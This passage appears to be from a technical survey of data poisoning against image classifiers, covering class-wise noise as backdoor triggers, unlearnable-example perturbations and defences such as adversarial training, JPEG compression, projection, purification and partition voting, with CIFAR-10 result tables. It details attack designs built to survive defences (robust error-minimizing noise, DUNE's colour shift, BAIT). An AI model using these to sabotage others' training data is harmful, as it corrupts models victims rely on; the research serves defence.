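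Backdoor triggers don't have to be patches. Cinà and colleagues also describe triggers that are blended into the whole image and triggers that are meaningful changes, such as sunglasses added to a face. Non-targeted attacks can also use patches. For example, Huang and colleagues used class-wise patterns that covered only a quarter of each image.

### Class-wise noise as a trigger

Class-wise noise, which adds the same faint pattern to every image of a class, is much like a blended trigger. If a network has learned to associate a pattern with the class "bird", adding that pattern to a picture of a ship should make the network classify the picture as a bird.

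Two kinds of experiment support this. One is Liu and colleagues' transplant test, in which some perturbations from non-targeted attacks worked unchanged as triggers on clean test images. However, those perturbations differed from image to image, and the network had learned to rely on them.

Truong and colleagues tested the other half of the comparison, a single faint pattern over the whole image. One of their triggers was a set of vertical stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave, blended into the image at 10% strength. On a colour scale of 0 to 1, the stripes add or subtract at most 0.04 (about 10 on a scale of 0 to 255), and the blending also reduces the image's own contrast by a tenth. On CIFAR-10, this trigger and a solid black square were the two most effective they tried. But they changed the labels of the images that carried the stripes, which makes a trigger easier to learn.

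Neither group tested class-wise error-minimizing noise, so its strength as a trigger remains an inference. That inference is strong when every training image carries the noise, because the network then has little else to learn from, but it is less certain when only some do. When Huang and colleagues added noise to every bird image, the network probably learned to identify birds by the pattern. If so, the pattern would act as a backdoor trigger for the label "bird".

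That possibility matters for data owners who protect their pictures this way, because a company that trains on them could end up with a classifier that responds to the owner's pattern. Anyone who recovered the pattern from a leaked original could then fool the classifier.

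## Defences and how far they restore accuracy

Low accuracy on clean test images shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the training images responsible or distinguish poisoning from a fault in the training code. Looking through the images helps little. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 poisoning attacks. When an attack changed the pixels but left the labels correct, the annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images, which is close to chance.

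### One model per source

A victim who collected images from several sources can look for poisoned ones by training a separate model on each source and comparing the models' accuracy on clean test images. Zhe and Sakuma tested this defence against parameter matching, their own attack for training sets that mix clean and altered images, and detected 100% of the poisoned sources. Once the victim separates the sources, the model for a poisoned source trains only on altered images. A ResNet-18 trained this way correctly classified 19.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 94.1% after training on clean data.

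Zhe and Sakuma point out that this defence requires the victim to do extra training. The extra computation should be moderate. If each model makes the usual number of passes over its own source, training all of them takes about as much computation as training one model on all the data. The victim then trains a final model on the sources that passed.

A harder requirement is knowing where each image came from and having enough images from each source to train a classifier. Photographs scraped from thousands of personal accounts and finished datasets without records of origin don't meet it. A small source also produces an inaccurate model even when its images are clean, so the victim has to compare sources of similar size. A saboteur who spread altered images evenly over all the sources would leave no clean source for comparison.

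### Adversarial training

If every image is altered, the victim has nothing to fall back on and has to change the training procedure instead. The best-studied option is adversarial training, which perturbs each image again at every step to make the current network's loss as high as possible:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\gamma\|_\infty \le \rho} \; \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i+\gamma;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

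Here δᵢ is the attacker's fixed perturbation, γ is the victim's own temporary one, and ρ, the training radius, is the most that γ may change any colour value. The attacker's perturbation satisfies ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε. If ρ is at least ε, the victim's permitted changes therefore include γ = −δᵢ, which turns the altered image back into the clean one. The maximum can't be smaller than the loss at that point, so

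$$\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\gamma\|_\infty \le \rho} \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i+\gamma;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Although the victim never sees the clean image, a network whose worst-case loss is low within a large enough radius of the altered image must also have a low loss on the clean one. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove that this also holds for whole distributions of images. They add that the guarantee disappears if the radius is smaller than the attacker's bound on the perturbation and becomes loose if it is larger.

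This stability reduces accuracy on clean images, an effect Tao and colleagues analyse in a simplified model. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature has an average of y, and many faint features each have an average of 0.01y, all with a standard deviation of 1. A linear classifier with weights w correctly classifies a share Φ(w·μ/‖w‖) of clean images, where μ contains the features' averages in clean images of class +1. With 30,000 faint features, the best classifier uses w = μ and correctly classifies Φ(2), or 97.7%, of clean images.

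Suppose the attacker moves every faint feature by 0.02 against the label, so that its average becomes −0.01y. Ordinary training then gives the faint features the wrong sign, and clean accuracy falls to Φ(−1), or 15.9%. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.02 gives them no weight, because a change of 0.02 is enough to reverse any of them. The classifier then relies on the strong feature alone, and its clean accuracy is Φ(1), or 84.1%. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the classifier no longer uses 30,000 features that were useful in clean data.

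The results with real images look similar. Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with the permuted version of adversarial poisoning at 8/255, and tested seven defences. Training on clean images with no defence gave 94.56% accuracy.

| Defence | What the victim does during training | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Perturbs images to raise the current loss | 83.01% |
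| Differentially private training | Limits the size of the gradients and adds noise to them | 24.61% |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of images and their labels | 15.86% |
| Gaussian smoothing | Blurs the images | 11.94% |
| CutMix | Pastes a patch of one image into another | 10.09% |
| Cutout | Blanks out part of each image | 8.11% |
| Random noise | Adds noise as strong as the perturbation | 6.55% |

Only adversarial training made the model usable, and the model still lost more than 11 points of accuracy. Much of that loss comes from the defence itself. Fowl and colleagues note that adversarial training lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 47.91% even when all the images are clean. It also takes far more computation, with each training step taking roughly eleven times as long as usual if the program uses ten gradient steps to find each γ.

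The victim can lose less accuracy by choosing a smaller radius. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several radii, with all perturbations bounded by 8/255. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent. Its last column is for a perturbation they designed to resist this defence.

| Training radius | Clean images | Error-minimizing | Adversarial poisoning (permuted) | Robust error-minimizing |
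|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.51 | 27.09 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 92.16 | 28.21 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 90.53 | 30.69 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 89.55 | 35.80 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 88.02 | 48.16 |

A radius of 1/255, an eighth of the attacker's bound, brought accuracy under adversarial poisoning to within 2.5 points of ordinary training on clean data. Error-minimizing noise required a radius of 3/255 or 4/255 on CIFAR-10, but only 1/255 on CIFAR-100 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The 8/255 radius that the inequality requires is therefore sufficient but not necessary. A network may stop relying on a faint pattern long before the permitted changes are large enough to erase it.

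Adversarial training can also make altered images worth keeping, so an owner can no longer say that the published images are useless. When 80% of the images carried error-minimizing noise, the ResNet-18 reached 91.14% accuracy with adversarial training at a radius of 2/255. Training the same way on only the clean 20% gave 83.37%. The altered images therefore added almost 8 points, compared with about 2.5 under ordinary training.

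### Noise that resists adversarial training

The last column of the table shows the attacker's reply. Error-minimizing noise lowers the loss at one point, the altered image itself, and adversarial training then looks for nearby points where the loss is still high. Fu and colleagues include that search in the computation of the noise:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \max_{\|\gamma\|_\infty \le \rho} \; \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i+\gamma;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

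The attacker now looks for a δᵢ that keeps the loss low throughout the neighbourhood the victim will search. The attacker also averages over random crops and flips when computing the noise. Without this averaging, accuracy at a radius of 4/255 was 89.41%, about the same as with clean images.

If the victim's radius is at least ε, δᵢ cannot push the worst-case loss below the loss on the clean image, because γ can cancel δᵢ completely. The attacker therefore has to assume a radius smaller than ε, and a victim can exceed that radius by accepting lower accuracy. In the table, accuracy rises from 30.69% to 48.16% as the radius doubles from 2/255 to 4/255.

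The effect also depends on the network and on how many images are altered. A DenseNet-121 trained with a radius of 4/255 reached 81.48%, compared with 83.27% on clean images. For the ResNet-18, leaving 20% of the images clean raised accuracy at that radius from 48.16% to 88.09%, compared with 79.41% from the clean images alone. At a radius of 2/255, adding the altered images did not improve accuracy over the clean images alone.

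### Compression, projection and purification

Adversarial training makes the network insensitive to small changes in an image. Several defences that need less computation are designed to remove the perturbation from the images before training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a range of them in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*. The results below are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with every training image perturbed.

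Image shortcut squeezing, proposed in 2023, uses ordinary image processing such as JPEG compression. JPEG divides a picture into blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine waves, and stores the fine ones imprecisely or not at all. This removes much of a faint, fine-grained pattern. JPEG compression raised accuracy under autoregressive noise from 11.68% to 81.33%.

Converting images to greyscale replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with one weighted average, so a pattern that raises red and lowers blue largely cancels out. This raised accuracy from 18.26% to 89.09% under error-minimizing noise, but lowered it from 31.41% to 20.99% under adversarial poisoning. Error-minimizing noise evidently depends on colour differences, unlike adversarial poisoning.

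Orthogonal projection, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proposed in their 2023 study of unlearnable datasets, removes whatever a linear classifier finds most useful. The victim trains a linear classifier on the altered images. Its weights give one direction in the 3,072-dimensional space of images for each class. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span these ten directions, the victim replaces every image x with

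$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

and trains the network on the result. The projection removes only ten of 3,072 dimensions, so most of the photograph survives. A pattern shared by a whole class lies almost entirely in those directions, and accuracy under class-wise random noise rose from 17.89% to 89.39%. Autoregressive noise has no such fixed directions, and accuracy rose only to 29.45%.

Generative purification uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The victim adds random noise to an altered image to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to restore a natural-looking picture. One such method, ECLIPSE, raised accuracy under adversarial poisoning to 86.33%. The victim needs a suitable diffusion model, and training one normally takes clean images of a similar kind.

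### Augmentations chosen to raise the loss

Random crops and flips don't disrupt most perturbations, because attackers allow for them. Stronger distortions might, and a victim can look for the ones that work. During the first part of training, UEraser makes several distorted versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. A low loss suggests that the network has found the shortcut, so the shortcut is probably most damaged in the version with the highest loss.

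In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) replace this trial and error with gradient steps. They first train a surrogate model on the altered images until it depends on the shortcut, then freeze it and learn which of up to 18 operations, such as shearing, blurring and colour changes, raise its loss most. Two penalties keep the distorted image close to the original, one measured in pixels and the other in the features of a pretrained network.

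With the learned distortions, a ResNet-18 reached 80.0% accuracy against error-minimizing noise, compared with 77.29% with distortions drawn at random from the same operations. UEraser, which uses only three kinds of distortion, reached 83.88%. It also did better against the other five perturbations tested. The learned distortions suit the pattern they were trained on and may fail on others. Distortions learned from error-minimizing noise gave 22.10% accuracy against autoregressive noise, while UEraser gave 89.36%.

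UEraser's results depend on long training. Dang and colleagues trained every network for 200 passes and used the worst-case selection in the first 50. Wang and colleagues trained for 80 passes and reached only 45.83% accuracy with UEraser's kind of augmentation on autoregressive noise. The shorter training is a likely reason for the gap, though the two groups' settings may have differed in other ways.

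### Which perturbations survive which defence

That gap of more than 40 points, for one defence against one type of noise, shows that figures from separate papers are a poor guide to how the methods rank. *APBench* (2023) introduced a benchmark to address this, running attacks and defences with standardized perturbations and training settings. The newer comparison by Wang and colleagues covers 13 perturbations and seven defences. The table gives its results for nine of the perturbations and six of the defences, as clean test accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

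| Perturbation | No defence | Adversarial training | Worst-case augmentation | Projection | Greyscale | JPEG | Purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 18.26 | 69.72 | 82.08 | 64.37 | 89.09 | 78.91 | 82.07 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 31.41 | 82.81 | 66.46 | 46.35 | 20.99 | 81.32 | 86.33 |
| Class-wise random | 17.89 | 84.72 | 90.23 | 89.39 | 60.94 | 81.09 | 87.08 |
| Synthetic patches | 22.73 | 81.19 | 85.93 | 89.73 | 67.83 | 79.50 | 84.58 |
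| Autoregressive | 11.68 | 83.80 | 45.83 | 29.45 | 38.87 | 81.33 | 87.16 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 25.81 | 59.12 | 43.34 | 30.18 | 66.16 | 80.99 | 82.05 |
| Self-Ensemble Protection | 9.42 | 62.51 | 22.79 | 12.58 | 9.66 | 81.12 | 82.59 |
| CUDA | 25.48 | 49.32 | 40.78 | 28.66 | 22.89 | 43.31 | 34.18 |
| DUNE | 13.26 | 24.96 | 19.55 | 12.81 | 10.18 | 28.88 | 57.49 |

Greyscale and projection work very well against some perturbations and not at all against others. JPEG compression is more reliable. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from between 9% and 31% to between 78.9% and 81.6% for 11 of the 13 perturbations. The narrow range of defended accuracies suggests that compression removes nearly all of each pattern, and that accuracy stays at about 80% because compression also removes detail from the photographs, which have little to begin with. Results were less uniform on the 100-class ImageNet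 subset, where JPEG raised accuracy under robust error-minimizing noise only from 20.93% to 24.23%.

The two exceptions in the JPEG column don't depend on faint, independent changes to pixels. CUDA applies the same small, blur-like filter to every image of a class. The seventh defence, COIN, uses random matrix transformations designed to counter such filters, and it raised accuracy under CUDA to 72.02%.

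Wang and colleagues' method, DUNE, combines a perturbation of up to 8/255 with a colour shift. The shift adds one constant to the red values of every image in a class, another to the green values and a third to the blue values. JPEG compression leaves the shift in place because it has no fine detail. When Wang and colleagues left out the colour shift, accuracy with JPEG compression rose from about 31% to 80.65%. Measures of visual similarity limit the shift instead of the 8/255 bound, so DUNE is allowed larger changes than most of the perturbations it outperforms. A victim who knows about the shift can also counter it by normalizing the colour channels of each image before compression, which raised accuracy to 67.97%.

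The best result in each row matters more to a victim than the average, because a victim with clean validation images can try all seven defences and keep the one that works best, while the attacker can't change the images after release. With the best defence for each perturbation, the victim recovers at least 82% accuracy against all of them except CUDA and DUNE. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, see the ability to test defences this way as a natural advantage over defenders against backdoors, who can't measure whether a defence has worked, because the model's ordinary accuracy was never low.

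Parameter matching at 25/255 resists several of these defences even when some images are clean. With 80% of the images altered, Zhe and Sakuma measured 60.2% accuracy without a defence, 63.4% with adversarial training and 67.1% with mixup. Projection lowered accuracy to 47.2%. Adversarial training with a normal radius may not cover perturbations this strong, and separating the sources remains the better defence.

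### Starting from pretrained weights

Many victims unintentionally weaken the attack by starting from a pretrained network. *When Priors Backfire* measured how much this helps when all layers remain trainable. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. When trained on clean images, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 84.10% and the pretrained ResNet-50 reached 86.48%.

| Perturbation | ResNet-18 from scratch | ResNet-18, pretrained | ResNet-50, pretrained |
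|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10.67 | 82.72 | 85.68 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 15.18 | 74.46 | 85.06 |
| Error-minimizing | 16.42 | 61.82 | 57.54 |
| Synthetic patches | 13.54 | 54.20 | 65.00 |
| Game Unlearnable Examples | 13.25 | 23.17 | 71.42 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 | 14.82 |

Pretraining the classifier removes nearly all the effect of some perturbations, and resistance to adversarial training does not carry over to pretraining. Computing the noise with a pretrained surrogate is not enough to restore the damage. Accuracy was still 59.84% with error-minimizing noise computed this way and 56.08% with robust error-minimizing noise.

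BAIT, the paper's own method, uses one perturbation per class and trains each to overrule the content of a picture. Write xⁱ for an image of class i, yⁱ for its label and δⁱ for the perturbation of its class. The program repeats two steps:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f(x^i+\delta^i;\theta),\,y^i\big), \qquad \min_{\delta^j}\; \ell\big(f(x^i+\delta^j;\theta'),\,y^j\big) \quad (j \ne i)$$

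The first step imitates the victim by fine-tuning a pretrained network on perturbed cat images labelled "cat". In the second, the program adds the frog perturbation to a cat image and adjusts the perturbation until the updated network classifies the image as "frog". A perturbation that can do this outweighs the features the network learned in pretraining. In effect, the program optimizes a backdoor trigger for every class. When the victim later trains on frog images that carry the frog perturbation, the network can rely on the perturbation rather than on the frog itself.

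The program starts with the wrong class to which the network already assigns the highest probability, then uses random classes, and ends with the least likely class. Accuracy was 23.68% with only the first stage and 14.40% with all three. The perturbations also work on other data, though less well. With a network pretrained on 100 other classes, perturbations computed on CIFAR-10 and added to a 100-class ImageNet subset left accuracy at 24.22%, compared with 37.72% to 59.44% for earlier methods.

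JPEG compression helps little unless it is severe. On the usual quality scale, where lower numbers mean stronger compression, accuracy under BAIT was only 20.41% at quality 30. At quality 10 it rose to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% for clean images compressed the same way, but compression this strong visibly degrades the images. Because BAIT's perturbations are class-wise, projection and subtracting a pattern recovered from a leaked original would also be natural countermeasures.

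### Voting among models trained on separate parts

The evidence for all these defences comes from experiments with known perturbations, and an attacker may invent new ones. Partition voting gives a guarantee that holds for changes of any size to a limited number of images. The victim divides the training set into k non-overlapping parts, trains one model on each, and classifies each test image by a vote among the models. The victim has to assign images to parts by a rule that the attacker can't influence by changing pixels, such as an image's position in a fixed list. The victim also has to fix all random choices in training, so that training on a part without altered images always produces the same model.

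Under these conditions, an altered image affects only one part and can change at most one vote. Let n_A be the number of votes that the winning class would get without the attack, and n_B the number for the runner-up. A changed vote does most harm when it moves from A to B, which reduces the lead by two. If the attacker alters m images, the result therefore can't change as long as

$$2m < n_A - n_B$$

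For example, suppose a victim divides the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts of 50, and a test image gets 700 votes for "ship" and 150 for the next class. The lead is 550, so an attacker must alter at least 275 images to change the answer. That would stop many targeted attacks, which often use a few hundred images or fewer.

Networks trained on only 50 photographs make many mistakes, so they will seldom agree as well as in the example. Larger parts give better models but a weaker guarantee. Fowl and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 82.30% with 5,000 clean images, but with parts of that size there are only ten models. Even if all ten agree, the guarantee covers no more than four altered images.

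The guarantee is of no use against non-targeted poisoning. A poison fraction of 40% is 20,000 images, so the lead would have to exceed 40,000 votes. That takes more than 40,000 models, most of them trained on a single image. With 1,000 parts, each part would contain 20 altered images on average, and the chance that a given part contains none is 0.6⁵⁰, or about 8 in a trillion. Altering all 5,000 bird images also far exceeds the limit. The guarantee does apply when a few hundred images spread over all classes are altered, but small perturbations to so few images hardly lower general accuracy.

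### Defences designed for other attacks

Most other defences against poisoning also assume that a few altered images produce a specific, hidden fault. Some backdoor defences search for the trigger by finding, for each class, the smallest pattern that makes the network assign other images to that class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor, and the defender can then train the network to ignore that pattern. This doesn't help against non-targeted poisoning. Even if class-wise noise works as a trigger, a network that ignores it is no better at classifying clean test images, which never contained it. Pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, has the same weakness, because removing the response to a pattern doesn't teach the network to recognize objects such as ships.

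Filters look for individual poisoned images and, as Geiping and colleagues note, rely on the poisoned share being small. Han and colleagues' filter, SAGE, compares each training image with a small set of images that experts have verified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, it found at least 480 in every test against targeted attacks and discarded less than 2% of the data.

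Even a perfect filter would do little against most non-targeted attacks. If every image is altered, filtering leaves the victim with no training data, and if every image in one class is altered, such as birds, it leaves no examples of that class. If only some images carry error-minimizing noise, removing them doesn't improve accuracy, since Huang and colleagues got slightly higher accuracy by keeping them. A filter would be more useful against parameter matching at 25/255, where the altered images do lower accuracy, but it would have to find 20,000 images instead of 500.
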